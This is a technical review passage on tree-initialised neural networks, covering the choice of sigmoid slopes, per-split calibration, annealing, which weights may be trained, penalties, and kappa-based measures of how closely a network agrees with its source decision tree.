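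Biau and colleagues recommend a gentler slope for the leaf units than for the split units, and use 1 for the leaves and 100 for the splits, because a gentle leaf unit passes a stronger gradient back to the splits. But the gentle slope also introduces a distortion, even for inputs far from every threshold. With perfectly hard splits and a leaf slope of γ₂ = 1, the correct leaf gets a weight of 0.73, and each leaf one wrong turn away gets 0.05. A full tree of depth 10 has ten such leaves for any input, and together they have almost two thirds as much weight as the correct one. Biau and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their networks do not start with exactly the forest's error.

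They also prove a bound on the difference between the soft and hard versions of a network. For inputs spread evenly over a unit cube, the mean squared difference is at most

2B²K²(e^(−2γ₂) + γ₂²K² ln(2γ₁)/γ₁),

where B is the largest absolute outcome and K is the number of leaves. The first term comes from softening the leaf units and the second from softening the splits. Steeper leaf units shrink the first term but magnify the second, so γ₁ has to grow faster than the square of γ₂. The bound gives no usable number for real networks. With 64 leaves and slopes of 100 and 1, it exceeds a million times B². Their proof that the method converges on the true function as the data grow also requires both slopes to keep increasing, whereas their experiments hold the leaf slope at 1.

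In *Model family selection for classification using Neural Decision Trees*, Mérida Montes de Oca, Kalogeratos and Mougeot (2020) tried both a much gentler leaf slope and a similar one. They tested four formulas for deriving γ₂ from γ₁ and kept the one that most often gave the best accuracy, a double logarithm that gives a leaf slope of only about 0.5 when the split slope is 100. At that setting, the correct leaf has a weight of 0.62 and a leaf one wrong turn away has 0.18. They blamed this softness for low agreement with the reference tree on one dataset even when the splits were steep, and called the choice of slopes an open problem.

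Two years later, Mérida, Kalogeratos and Mougeot (2022), in *To tree or not to tree?*, switched to γ₂ = γ₁^(1/1.1), which turns a split slope of 100 into a leaf slope of 66. They wanted a network that starts out identical to its tree and departs from it gradually. They argue that a much gentler leaf slope would let the paths between splits change without constraint while the splits themselves adjusted gradually. They also warn that making the leaf units steeper than the splits can destroy the information from the tree and prevent proper training. The last row of the table above shows how this can happen.

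Of the two recommendations, the gentle leaf slope helps accuracy, and the similar slopes help keep the tree's paths. But similar slopes keep the paths only while both are steep. When γ₁ is 1, the 2022 formula makes γ₂ 1 as well, the setting that gave the prediction of 5.7 in the example. When both slopes are very steep, the formula's leaf units again round to exactly 1 and block the gradient for all but a few inputs.

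### Calibrating each split from the data

Wang and colleagues give every split its own slope. Their method, TreePIN², measures how far the training examples at a split typically lie from its threshold by averaging the median distances on the two sides. It then pulls this local margin towards a typical value for the whole tree, more strongly for splits that few examples reach.

Suppose 1,000 examples reach the root of the three-leaf tree, at a typical distance of 0.25, and 500 reach the second split, at a typical distance of 0.10. The tree's reference value is then 0.158, and the adjusted margins are 0.205 for the root and 0.132 for the second split.

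Next, each split gets a target response κ, the share of an input at the typical distance that should go to the correct branch. The highest target is 0.99. The lowest is 0.85 for regression and two-class problems, falling to 0.78 for ten classes. A split gets a higher target if more examples reach it and if it separates the outcomes better. For example, if the root scores highest on both measures and the second split scores half as much on each, their regression targets are 0.99 and 0.91.

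The slope follows from the requirement that the sigmoid equal the target at the margin M:

α = ln(κ/(1 − κ)) / M

This gives slopes of about 22 for the root and 18 for the second split. The second split's smaller margin would make its slope steeper, but its lower target more than offsets this. TreePIN² keeps all slopes between 0.5 and 150.

The third stage looks for a single multiplier for all the slopes by comparing a soft model's predictions with the tree's on the training inputs. It tries 1, 2, 4 and 8 until one passes, then narrows down the smallest passing value by repeated halving. If none passes, it goes back to 1. To pass, the soft model must agree with the tree on at least 65% of inputs when there are two classes, and 58% when there are ten. For regression, the typical gap between the two sets of predictions must be at most 0.45 times the standard deviation of the tree's predictions.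 These requirements are lenient. With two equally common classes, a model that always predicted the same class could agree with the tree on about half the inputs.

Classification has a further stage that makes the splits softer again. It sets a new target halfway between the agreement reached so far and the minimum. For a two-class tree, where the minimum is 65%, a soft model that agreed with the tree on 95% of inputs would get a new target of 80%. The procedure tries multipliers from 0.25 upwards, picks one that gives roughly the softest splits that still meet the target, and checks it on all the training inputs.

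The soft model used throughout the search only approximates the network. It uses products where the network uses rectified sums, and it uses the class proportions in every leaf, while the network counts only each leaf's most common class. If a leaf has five conditions with a share of 0.8 each, the product usually still picks the right class, but the rectified sum is 0. In a full tree with equally soft splits, every other leaf also gets 0, so all classes tie and the network can't choose between them.

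### How close the calibrated network is to its tree

Wang and colleagues measured the real networks before training, using 20 random divisions of each dataset. The table gives average results for five of their six classification tasks, on validation data not used for fitting the tree or for calibration.

| Task | Tree's accuracy | Network's accuracy before training | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
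| Breast Cancer | 92.9% | 53.2% | 54.0% |
| Banknote | 96.5% | 61.9% | 62.2% |
| Wine | 89.9% | 66.5% | 68.6% |
| Digits | 65.7% | 50.7% | 72.6% |
| Spambase | 90.2% | 73.3% | 78.0% |

On Breast Cancer, a two-class task, the network disagrees with its tree on nearly half the inputs. Agreement on Breast Cancer and Banknote is below the 65% that the search requires of the stand-in. Agreement also varies widely, with standard deviations between 7 and 19 percentage points. Ties at zero could explain some of the disagreement, since these trees have up to five splits on a path.

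For regression, Wang and colleagues divide the typical gap between the network's and the tree's predictions by the standard deviation of the training outcomes. The result is 0.30 on Protein, 0.48 on Diabetes, 0.53 on Airfoil, 0.59 on both California and Concrete, and 0.62 on Gas. For comparison, predicting the average for every house in the California data would give about 0.78.

Five of these six errors exceed the 0.45 limit set for the stand-in, even though they are measured relative to the spread of the outcomes. The stand-in's error is measured relative to the spread of the tree's predictions, which is smaller, so the same error would be a larger number on that scale. Protein's error of 0.30 probably exceeds the limit too once converted, because its tree explains only about 28% of the variance, which makes 0.30 roughly 0.56 on the stand-in's scale.

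A network this far from its reference tree keeps the tree's thresholds and paths in its weights, but its predictions are quite different. Even before training, an explanation read from the tree would often not match the network's prediction.

### Why a worse start can end better

Wang and colleagues also trained versions with a fixed slope of 20 at every split. They measured the macro-F1 score on Digits, a dataset of small images of handwritten numerals. This score is an average over the ten classes, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it.

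| Digits, macro-F1 | Fixed slope of 20 | Calibrated slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.6% | 47.2% |
| Average over passes 1 to 10 | 88.3% | 93.8% |
| After 50 passes | 94.5% | 97.2% |

The network with the fixed slope starts level with the tree, which scores 64.7%. Networks with calibrated slopes start 17 points lower, overtake the fixed-slope network during the first ten training passes on average, and end ahead in all 20 divisions of the data. This fits the view that softer splits learn faster because more examples influence each threshold.

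Of the five tasks in this comparison, only Digits showed a statistically significant difference after training. On Spambase, calibration lowered the starting score from 88.6% to 63.8%, yet both versions finished at 93.4%. A smaller study of all six classification tasks, with ten divisions each, also found a significant final gain only on Digits.

In the three regression tasks, calibration improved the starting point. On Concrete, the initial error was 12.3 megapascals with calibration and 13.9 with the fixed slope. Feature scale probably explains the reversal. For Digits and Spambase, Wang and colleagues scaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1, so with a slope of 20, an input half a standard deviation from the threshold gets a share of 0.99995. For regression, they scaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 on the training data. The same slope then makes a fairly soft split, and an input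 a tenth of the range from the threshold gets a share of only 0.88.

It is unclear how much calculating a separate slope for each split helps. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the calibrated slopes among the splits, the final score changed by only 0.1 points on Digits and 0.4 on Spambase, less than the variation between runs. The overall level of softness may matter more than which split gets which slope. The comparison used only one fixed slope for all splits, so a gentler one might have done as well on Digits, and it would be much simpler to choose than separate slopes.

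### Raising slopes during training

Training a network's weights can make its splits harder or softer even if nobody plans it, because doubling a split unit's weights and bias doubles its slope. How the slope is stored affects how quickly it changes. TreePIN² multiplies every split total by a fixed 20 and stores weights that are smaller by the same factor. Wang and colleagues note that using a different multiplier and adjusting the weights to match would leave the starting predictions unchanged but could alter later training.

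Annealing gradually steepens the slopes on a schedule, starting with gentle ones for learning. *Deep Neural Decision Trees* (2018) offers it as an option for making the final model more deterministic. Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, tested it on 10,000 artificial examples with two features and four classes. Their trees had 63 oblique splits and started from random weights. They expressed softness as a temperature (1 divided by the slope) and multiplied it by the same factor at each stage. After training, they replaced the soft splits with hard ones and measured accuracy again.

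| Slope during training | Soft tree | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.01 | 46.90% | 27.05% |
| Fixed at 1 | 90.35% | 83.10% |
| Fixed at 100 | 77.55% | 76.05% |
| Raised from 0.01 to 100 | 80.70% | 80.65% |
| Raised from 1 to 100 | 91.85% | 91.80% |

Raising the slope from 1 to 100 during training gave the best soft tree, and after hardening it got only one fewer of the 2,000 test examples right. Starting with too low a slope lowered the score by 11 points, even though the final slope was the same. Moayyedi and Yang therefore advise matching the starting slope to the range of the features, and suggest 1 for standardised data.

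The experiment covers one artificial dataset, and the result may not carry over to tree-initialised networks. Starting with gentle slopes makes such a network a less exact copy of its reference tree before training begins, a problem that doesn't arise with random initialisation. Raising the slopes later makes the splits hard again, but with whatever thresholds and weights training has produced by then.

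*Learning Accurate Decision Trees with Bandit Feedback via Quantized Gradient Descent* (2021) objects that annealing never outputs a hard tree, and that converting the result to one can lose a lot of accuracy. Moayyedi and Yang's results support the concern about accuracy for a slope that stays at 1, which lost 7 points, but not for one that ends at 100. The 2021 paper instead uses hard splits for predictions and smooth ones only for gradients, as *GradTree* does. The drawback, as Marton points out, is that the gradients then come from a slightly different function than the predictions.

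Steep slopes can also make training numerically unstable. In *Differentiable Decision Tree via "ReLU+Argmin" Reformulation*, Mao and colleagues (2025) address this by solving a series of training problems, each a closer approximation to a hard tree than the last. Their oblique trees beat CART by 7.54% on average, though that figure reflects the whole method, not just the annealing.

*Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) gradually reduces the number of leaves each input reaches instead of changing the slopes. Each input starts with, for example, its four best-matching leaves, and training cuts that number to one. The gradient is then no longer useful for adjusting the splits, so the second phase updates only the formulas in the leaves. Early in that phase, each leaf also trains on inputs for which it was the second-best match. These inputs lie near the leaf's borders,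 where new inputs may fall on either side, and including them reduces overfitting.

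## Choosing which parts of the network may change in training

Gradient descent changes only the weights that are left free, and the rest stay as the reference tree set them. Freeing more weights gives the network more ways to fit the data, but it also puts more of the tree's readable properties at risk. Yu and colleagues describe four levels of freedom, each adding to the one before:

1. The leaf predictions may change.
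2. The thresholds may change too.
3. Each split may also put weight on any feature, instead of only the one it tests in the tree.
4. The connections between splits and leaves may change as well, including those that start at zero.

### What survives at each level

The table shows which of the four properties of a small, readable tree remain. It applies when hard splits replace the soft ones after training, because soft splits send an input down several paths at any level.

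| Level | One feature and threshold per split | One path per input | One prediction per leaf | Small enough to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes, with new thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Only with few features |
| 4 | No | No | No | No |

Level 1 changes only the numbers in the tree's leaves and doesn't need soft splits. It often can't improve a single regression tree, because CART already stores the average outcome in each leaf, and no other number gives a lower squared error on the examples used to build the tree. Level 1 can help if the data or the loss function has changed, or if the model contains many trees. Boosting, for example, sets the leaves of each new tree without revising the leaves of earlier trees, so adjusting them all together can reduce the error.

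At level 2, every split keeps its feature and the tree keeps its layout, but moving thresholds can still make part of the tree useless. Suppose one split tests whether x₁ > 0.5, and a later split on its "yes" side tests whether x₁ > 0.8. If training lowers the second threshold to 0.45, every input that reaches that split passes the test, and no input reaches the leaf on its "no" side. The tree remains valid, but a reader has to notice that the second test does nothing.

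*Editable XAI* has a narrower option that trains only the thresholds and freezes even the leaf predictions. Users can also lock a single threshold. The network has two units for each split, so this means freezing two biases.

Level 3 turns axis-aligned splits into oblique ones. In the three-leaf example, training might change the root's weights on x₁ and x₂ from 1 and 0 to 0.8 and 0.5, and its bias from −0.5 to −0.6. The split "x₁ > 0.5" then becomes "0.8x₁ + 0.5x₂ > 0.6".

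The new test requires x₁ to exceed 0.75 − 0.625x₂, so the threshold on x₁ depends on x₂. It is 0.75 when x₂ is 0 and 0.125 when x₂ is 1. The input (0.6, 0.1) passed the old test and fails the new one, while (0.4, 0.8) does the opposite. With more features, there are also far more numbers to read. A tree with 31 splits on 30 features would go from 31 thresholds to 961 weights and biases.

The zero weights start to change immediately, because a weight's gradient depends on the value of its feature and not on whether the weight is currently zero. Adam evens out the step sizes, so its first step changes almost every free weight by about the learning rate, which Biau and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both set to 0.001. Like Banerjee's weak connections, these small weights matter mainly for features with large values.

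At level 4, a leaf unit can fire for an input that doesn't meet every condition on its path. Suppose training changes leaf C's weights on the two splits from 1 and 1 to 2 and 0.3, and leaves its bias at −1.5. For the input (0.6, 0.2), split 1 outputs +1 and split 2 outputs −1, so leaf C's total is 2 − 0.3 − 1.5 = 0.2 and it fires. Leaf B, the correct leaf, also fires. The network adds their predictions of 20 and 40 and returns 60, although no leaf of the tree predicts more than 40. Following the tree by hand therefore no longer gives the network's answer, even if all the units are hard.

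### Accuracy at each level

Yu and colleagues tested the four levels in 2019 on three prediction tasks: whether a client will repay a loan (Credit, 250,000 training records), whether a flight will be late (Flight, about 14 million) and whether someone will click on an advertisement (Criteo, 44 million). They started from boosted collections of 100 trees with 25 or 30 leaves each, fitted with LightGBM. A warm start set the trainable weights to the values from the trees, while a cold start set them to random values and took only the frozen weights from the trees.

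The scores are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is the chance level.

| Warm start / cold start | Credit | Flight | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trees | 0.792 | 0.745 | 0.776 |
| Level 1 | 0.795 / 0.787 | 0.747 / 0.746 | 0.783 / 0.783 |
| Level 2 | 0.773 / 0.757 | 0.724 / 0.612 | 0.757 / 0.751 |
| Level 3 | 0.619 / 0.620 | 0.782 / 0.773 | 0.804 / 0.803 |
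| Level 4 | 0.618 / 0.622 | 0.770 / 0.753 | 0.804 / 0.803 |
| Ordinary network | 0.596 | 0.720 | 0.797 |

Level 1 performed slightly better than the trees in all three tasks. The large gains came at level 3, but the splits also stop being readable at that level. On Credit, levels 1 and 2 train about 2,500 and 4,900 parameters, while level 3 trains 3.4 million. Level 4 adds relatively few more and brought no further gain with the full data.

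Level 2 did worse than the original trees on every task, even though it can do everything that level 1 can. Overfitting can't explain this on Criteo, where level 2 had 5,900 trainable numbers and 44 million records. Yu and colleagues offer no explanation, but the soft splits may be the cause. Level 1 can work with hard splits, but level 2 needs soft ones, and their formula gives every split a starting slope of 1. Training can make the splits steeper at level 3 but not at level 2, where the feature weights are frozen. If this is the cause, a steeper starting slope might fix level 2, which would matter a lot for readability.

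On Credit, levels 3 and 4 fell from 0.79 to about 0.62. Yu and colleagues call this "slight overfitting", which seems too mild for a model that lost more than half of its advantage over chance. Overfitting may also not be the only cause. An ordinary network did badly on Credit too, and Yu and colleagues don't mention rescaling the features, which included credit and income.

They also repeated the experiment with random samples of the training data. These are the results for Flight with a warm start.

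| Share of training data | Original trees | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.734 | 0.734 | 0.720 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| 10% | 0.743 | 0.744 | 0.728 | 0.753 | 0.754 |
| 30% | 0.742 | 0.742 | 0.730 | 0.762 | 0.768 |
| 70% | 0.742 | 0.741 | 0.730 | 0.777 | 0.781 |

With 1% of the data, or about 140,000 records, no level beat the trees, but levels 3 and 4 did with ten times as many. On Criteo, the same change happened between 440,000 and 4.4 million records. Differences of about 0.01 may be noise, since level 4 scored 0.781 on 70% of the Flight data but only 0.770 on all of it. The results include no measure of variation between runs.

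The gap between warm and cold starts indicates how much the values copied from the tree matter. On Flight at level 2, starting from random thresholds and leaf values lowered the score by 0.11. On Criteo at levels 3 and 4, the gap was less than 0.001. With that much data and that much of the network free to change, copying the tree's thresholds made no visible difference to accuracy.

Two additions raised the scores at level 4. The first was dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Applying it to a tenth of the leaf units raised the Flight score to 0.788 and the Criteo score to 0.805. This suits a collection of 100 trees, where the other trees can compensate, but in a single tree it would remove the only active leaf one time in ten. The second addition, training the encoding of categories as well, raised the scores to 0.807 and 0.810. It makes the inputs hard to read,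 because unnamed learned numbers replace the one-hot columns.

### Training only the tree's own connections

In their sparse version, Biau and colleagues instead let training change every connection that exists in the tree, including those between splits and leaves, but not add new ones. In their fully connected version, all weights may change. They enforce the sparse version by multiplying the weights by a mask, a grid with a 1 for each permitted connection and a 0 for every other, which keeps the forbidden weights at zero.

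A mask on the first layer keeps each split on its original feature. If the root's weight on x₁ changes to 0.8 and its bias to −0.6, the split still tests only that feature, x₁ > 0.75. But training can still change the paths. The change to leaf C that led to the prediction of 60 used only connections already in the tree, so the mask would not have prevented it. Biau and colleagues write that sparse training "retains some degree of interpretability", which is fair if it refers to the splits.

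Sparse training therefore keeps single-feature splits but can break the paths, while level 3 keeps the paths but can make a split use several features. Masking the first layer and freezing the path connections would preserve both properties. It would also let each split adjust its own slope, which level 2 does not allow. Neither Biau and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tested this combination.

The next table compares the two versions on seven regression datasets. Each forest had 30 trees with a depth of at most 6. Each tree's network was trained separately, and the networks' predictions were then averaged. The figures are root mean squared errors on test data, averaged over ten random splits of each dataset.

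| Dataset | Forest | Sparse | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG | 3.44 | 3.28 | 3.20 |
| Housing | 4.78 | 4.59 | 4.34 |
| Crime | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Forest Fires | 95.47 | 68.51 | 54.47 |
| Wisconsin | 45.63 | 40.70 | 37.12 |
| Concrete | 8.39 | 7.42 | 6.28 |
| Protein | 5.06 | 4.82 | 4.82 |

Fully connected networks were never worse than sparse ones here, but only on Concrete was the gap clearly larger than the variation between divisions. The sparse networks achieved a little under half of the total improvement on Concrete and all of it on Protein, by far the largest dataset. The gap on Forest Fires is large but uncertain, because the standard deviations are about 35. When all 30 trees trained together as one large network, the sparse version did slightly better than the fully connected one on Auto MPG, Housing and Wisconsin.

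On several of these datasets, forbidding new connections reduced performance little or not at all, though results from forests may not apply to a single tree.

### Does unrestricted training leave the tree mostly intact?

A network might stay close to its tree even if training can change every weight. Lutz and colleagues found some support for this. They copied a forest or a boosted collection of trees into the first two layers of a network, added further layers with random weights, and trained everything. On the Housing data, histograms of the weights in the first two layers looked much the same before and after training, with most weights still near zero. They conclude that starting from trees acts as an implicit restraint.

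A histogram shows how many weights have each size, but not which ones. If a split lost its weight on income and gained an equal one on location, the histogram would stay the same. The random layers could also have done much of the learning, so that the copied layers needed to change less. The result makes it likely that most of the unused connections stay weak, but it doesn't show that any particular split is preserved.

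Wang and colleagues also train every weight, without any constraint to keep the network close to its tree. After 50 passes, their networks did better than the source trees on 11 of 12 tasks. But they did not do significantly better on any task than networks of the same size with either of two standard random initialisations, He and Xavier. Starting from a tree mainly saved training time, since on 11 tasks the typical converted network needed fewer updates to match the final score of the He networks. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that two networks work in the same way, but it gives no reason to think that the trained network still relies on the tree's rules.

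### Symbolic Branch Networks

*Symbolic Branch Networks* (Rodríguez-Salas, 2025) combines a mask with frozen weights and argues that the result stays interpretable. The network has one hidden unit per branch, where a branch is the path from the root to the last split before a leaf. The feature-to-branch weight matrix connects each unit to the features on its branch. The branch-to-class matrix connects it to the classes of the training examples that reached the end of the branch, with larger weights for classes that were more common there.

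In the main variant, SBN, training can change the feature-to-branch weights, but a mask prevents new connections, and the branch-to-class matrix is frozen. A second variant, SBN*, freezes both matrices and trains only two overall multipliers and some normalisation layers, which rescale and shift the values passing through the network.

Rodríguez-Salas compared both with XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, on 28 datasets with three or more classes. A win in the table means statistically significantly higher accuracy across ten random splits of the data. The results also include two variants from the paper's appendix.

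| Trained matrices | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (SBN*) | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| Branch-to-class only | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| Feature-to-branch only (SBN) | 19 | 6 | 3 |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 4 |

The second row is a count of the individual results, because the totals printed under them do not match.

SBN's largest gain was on the balance-scale dataset, where accuracy rose from 85.5% to 95.8%. Its largest drop was on gesture segmentation, where accuracy fell from 66.4% to 56.9%. Training the second matrix as well did not help overall, so freezing it does not seem to hurt performance. On 27 two-class datasets, SBN did worse than XGBoost, with 6 wins, 12 losses and 9 ties. Rodríguez-Salas acknowledges that the shared training settings favoured the multiclass problems. The comparison also leaves out the trees the networks were built from, so we cannot tell from it how much the conversion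 itself gained or lost.

The claim about interpretability is harder to accept. Rodríguez-Salas writes that every branch still represents the same path in the trees after training, but also that thresholds and inequality tests "are not preserved". A starting weight in the feature-to-branch matrix depends only on how often the feature appears on the branches of the branch's tree, not on the threshold or direction of the test.

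The starting weights can fail to distinguish a tree's branches. Suppose the root tests x₁, both of its branches then test x₂, and all four ends are leaves. This gives two hidden units, one for each side of the root. Both branches use x₁ and x₂, so both units start with a weight of 1 on each feature and compute the same sum. The two units therefore rise and fall together, even though no input can belong to both branches of the tree. SBN* never changes these weights. SBN can separate the two units, but how they separate depends on the training data, and nothing in training pushes them toward the tree's two regions.

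Measured against the four properties, little remains of a readable tree:

- No unit tests a feature against a threshold. In the bank credit example, the network could report that loan status and balance contributed to a refusal, but not that a balance of 10,354.5 would have been enough to pass the test.
- No input follows a single path. Every unit can contribute to every prediction, and the proposed explanations list only the units that contributed most.
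- Each unit has fixed class weights, which resembles a leaf with a fixed prediction. But the normalisation layer in front of them has a trainable scale for each unit, and if that scale turns negative, the unit's votes are reversed.
- The networks have between about 150 and 48,000 hidden units.

The mask can also leave the network almost unrestricted. On the balance-scale dataset, which has only four features, it removes less than 4% of the possible connections, so almost every unit can use every feature.

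Rodríguez-Salas measures the overall importance of a feature by the share of branches that contain it. This number comes from the mask and cannot change during training, even if all of the feature's weights fall to zero. It therefore describes the original trees rather than the trained network. The method does preserve a record of which features appeared together on a branch. That may be useful to an expert, but Rodríguez-Salas leaves studies with experts to future work.

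### Penalties and early stopping

Freezing and masking forbid a change outright. A softer restraint allows it at a price, by adding a penalty to the loss function.

The most direct penalty is on distance from the starting weights. The loss becomes J + λ Σ(w − w₀)², where w₀ is a weight's starting value and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the split that changed from "x₁ > 0.5" to "0.8x₁ + 0.5x₂ > 0.6", the sum is 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.30. Ordinary weight decay, which Yu and colleagues used in small amounts, pulls weights towards zero instead. This keeps the new weight on x₂ small but also shrinks the weight on x₁, which makes the split softer.

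Penalising the parameters' distance from their initial values is a plausible approach for tree-initialised networks, but none of the experiments above tried it. This distance is also an imperfect measure of how much the tree has changed. Doubling a split's weights and bias changes the parameters a lot but leaves the hard split in the same place, while a tiny shift of a threshold can change many predictions if many data points lie near it.

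Another penalty favours splits on a single feature, and Siu (2019) uses it in TreeGrad, a method described in *Transferring Tree Ensembles to Neural Networks*. TreeGrad first trains oblique splits with fixed paths, then reduces each split to one feature, and then trains the network a little more. The penalty combines the number of non-zero weights with the sum of their absolute values. The sum pushes every weight towards zero with equal strength, so it can reduce weak weights to exactly zero. A squared penalty rarely does this because its push weakens as a weight shrinks.

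When limited to one tree, TreeGrad had the highest accuracy on four of seven datasets, compared with trees from LightGBM and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. It did much worse on some others, such as soybean diseases, where its accuracy was 66% and scikit-learn's was 89%. These results do not show how the penalty would affect a converted tree, because Siu kept the layout from LightGBM but reset all the weights to random values before training.

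Even if the penalty works on a converted tree and makes each split readable by leaving it with one feature, that feature may not be the one the reference tree tested. Applying the penalty only to weights that started at zero would favour the original features, but this is also untested.

A third kind of penalty is on the difference between the network's predictions and the reference tree's, instead of on weights. With squared errors, this is the same as training on adjusted outcomes. If the true outcome is y and the tree predicts t, the loss (f − y)² + λ(f − t)² is lowest when the network's output f equals (y + λt)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, a true outcome of 30 and a tree prediction of 20, the adjusted outcome is 25. The penalty limits how far predictions move from the tree's, but the network could still match the tree's predictions with oblique splits and broken paths.

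*Editable XAI* includes such a term when it trains all the weights, and lets users set its strength with a slider. One part of the paper applies the term to the network's own predictions, and another applies it to the predictions of a surrogate tree fitted to imitate the network. Only the first version can guide gradient descent directly, because gradients cannot pass back through the fitting of a tree.

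The system also has a term for the number of edits (inserting, deleting or changing a node) that separate the surrogate tree from the user's tree. Changes to rules that the user wants to protect count for more. The number of edits has no gradient either, so a second model learns to predict it from the network's weights. As printed, the formula penalises errors in that prediction rather than the number of edits, so it is unclear how strongly it discourages changes to the tree. The authors used both terms on tree-initialised networks, but their user study evaluates the whole system and gives no separate result for either term.

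Early stopping is the most common restraint in practice. Biau and colleagues trained for 100 passes and kept the weights from the pass with the lowest error on validation data. If no pass beat the forest, they kept the forest's predictions, which partly explains why their networks never did worse than the forests. Lutz and colleagues also kept the weights from the best pass.

Wang and colleagues always trained for 50 passes. On the Diabetes data, their networks finished with an average error of 65.4, slightly worse than the tree's 64.2. Yet nine of the 20 networks had at some point matched the final score of the corresponding He network, and the He networks finished at 56.1 on average. Stopping earlier would have kept the better versions of those nine networks.

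This form of early stopping protects accuracy but limits departure from the tree only incidentally. If the validation error keeps falling for 100 passes, the weights can keep drifting for all 100. A rule that stopped training once agreement with the reference tree fell below, say, 95% would limit the departure directly, but none of these studies used one.

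## Measuring agreement with the reference tree

A rule that stops training when agreement drops below 95% works only if the measure of agreement detects the changes that matter. The usual measures compare the tree's predictions with the network's, so they don't show how the network reaches its predictions. They also depend heavily on how common each class is and how accurate the two models are.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

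Raw agreement is the share of inputs for which the network and the reference tree predict the same class. Craven and Shavlik call this measure fidelity in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, where they compare a trained network with a tree extracted from it.

Two unrelated models can agree often if one class is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

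Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if the models' predictions were independent but each model still predicted each class as often as it does now.

Suppose a tree and a network each predict "positive" for 100 of 1,000 cases, and they agree on 900. Because both models make the same number of positive predictions, only the tree predicts "positive" in 50 of the 100 disagreements, and only the network does in the other 50.

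| | Network positive | Network negative |
|---|---|---|
| Tree positive | 50 | 50 |
| Tree negative | 50 | 850 |

Unrelated models with these proportions would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 of cases, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The network repeats only half of the tree's positive predictions, even though the two models agree on 90% of cases.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove that if the network copies the tree's answer in some share of cases and otherwise picks a class at random, in the same proportions as the tree, kappa equals the share of copied answers. In the example, a network that copied 44% of answers would match about 44 of the 100 positives by copying and 6 by chance, which gives the 50 in the table. If the two models predict the classes in different proportions, kappa also reflects that mismatch,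 so it helps to report the proportions too.

The correction matters less when there are many classes. An agreement of 73% gives a kappa of 0.70 if both models predict ten classes equally often, but only 0.46 with two classes.

### The Bank Marketing example

*bank-marketing* (Cortez and Moro, 2015) describes a dataset of phone calls in which a Portuguese bank tried to sell term deposits. The task is to predict whether the client will subscribe. In 88.3% of the 45,211 records, the client did not.

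Wang and colleagues' sixth classification task had the highest agreement before training. The networks matched their trees on 88.2% of validation records, compared with 54% to 78% on the other five tasks. But the networks' macro-F1 score was only 50.6%, against 63.9% for the trees.

A model that always predicted "no" would have an accuracy of 88.3% and a macro-F1 of 46.9%, the average of its F1 scores of 93.8% for "no" and 0 for "yes". The untrained networks did only slightly better, with an accuracy of 88.6% and a macro-F1 of 50.6%. These two averages imply that the networks predicted a subscription for roughly 0.6% of records, although 11.7% are a "yes".

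The same averages limit kappa to about 0.08. A tree that agrees with such a network on 88.2% of records must predict "yes" for about 11% to 12% of them, and kappa would reach 0.08 only if every "yes" from the network matched one from the tree. This limit is rough because agreement varied a lot between the 20 runs, but it is far below the raw agreement of 88.2%.

Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. The trees were right on 85.1% of records, and the networks built from them were right on more. Calculating agreement separately for the records where the tree predicts "yes" would reveal the problem.

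### Agreement between numerical predictions

Regression models rarely predict exactly the same number, so the natural measure of agreement is the size of the gap between their predictions. Wang and colleagues use the root-mean-square difference between the network's predictions f and the tree's predictions t, divided by the standard deviation s of the training outcomes: √(mean of (f − t)²) / s.

The same root-mean-square difference between a network and its tree can come from very different patterns of disagreement. It is 2 if the network differs from the tree by 2 on every input, and also if the network matches the tree on 99% of inputs and differs by 20 on the rest. The first pattern suggests slightly softened splits or adjusted leaf values, and the second suggests that a few inputs now reach the wrong leaf. Reporting the median and the largest differences as well helps distinguish the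 two.

### The limits set by accuracy

How often two models agree depends partly on how often each is right. Let a be the tree's accuracy and b the network's.

Let a be the tree's accuracy and b the network's. The models disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. This happens on at least |a − b| of inputs, so agreement is at most 1 − |a − b|. They agree whenever both are right. The tree is wrong on 1 − a of inputs and the network on 1 − b, so both are right on at least a + b − 1, and agreement is at least that high. With accuracies of 90% and 95%, for example, agreement must be between 85% and 95%.

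*Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares image classifiers with people, gives similar limits on how often both are right or both are wrong about the same case. With two classes, this is the same as how often their predictions agree. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), on compressed language models, proves that two models with accuracies a and b are both right in at least a + b − 1 of cases.

If the network is perfect, b is 1 and both limits equal a, so the network agrees with the tree exactly as often as the tree is right, regardless of how the network works internally.

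Mérida and colleagues report a result that fits this on a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms. Their trees had an accuracy of 0.983, the trained networks had an accuracy of 1.000, and kappa between them was 0.967. The dataset's description file, *agaricus lepiota.names*, lists 51.8% of the mushrooms as edible, so the chance level is about 0.50. Raw agreement of 0.983 then gives a kappa of 0.966, which matches the reported value apart from rounding.

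The kappa of 0.967 thus reflects only the network's accuracy. Any perfect classifier would have scored the same, including one built without the tree. The earlier experiments of Mérida Montes de Oca and colleagues support this. Their best mushroom networks had a leaf slope of about 0.3, compared with 3.5 in the later work, but kappa was again 0.967.

The limits also help where nobody measured agreement. Wang and colleagues report agreement only before training, but the accuracies after training narrow the range of values it could have had by then.

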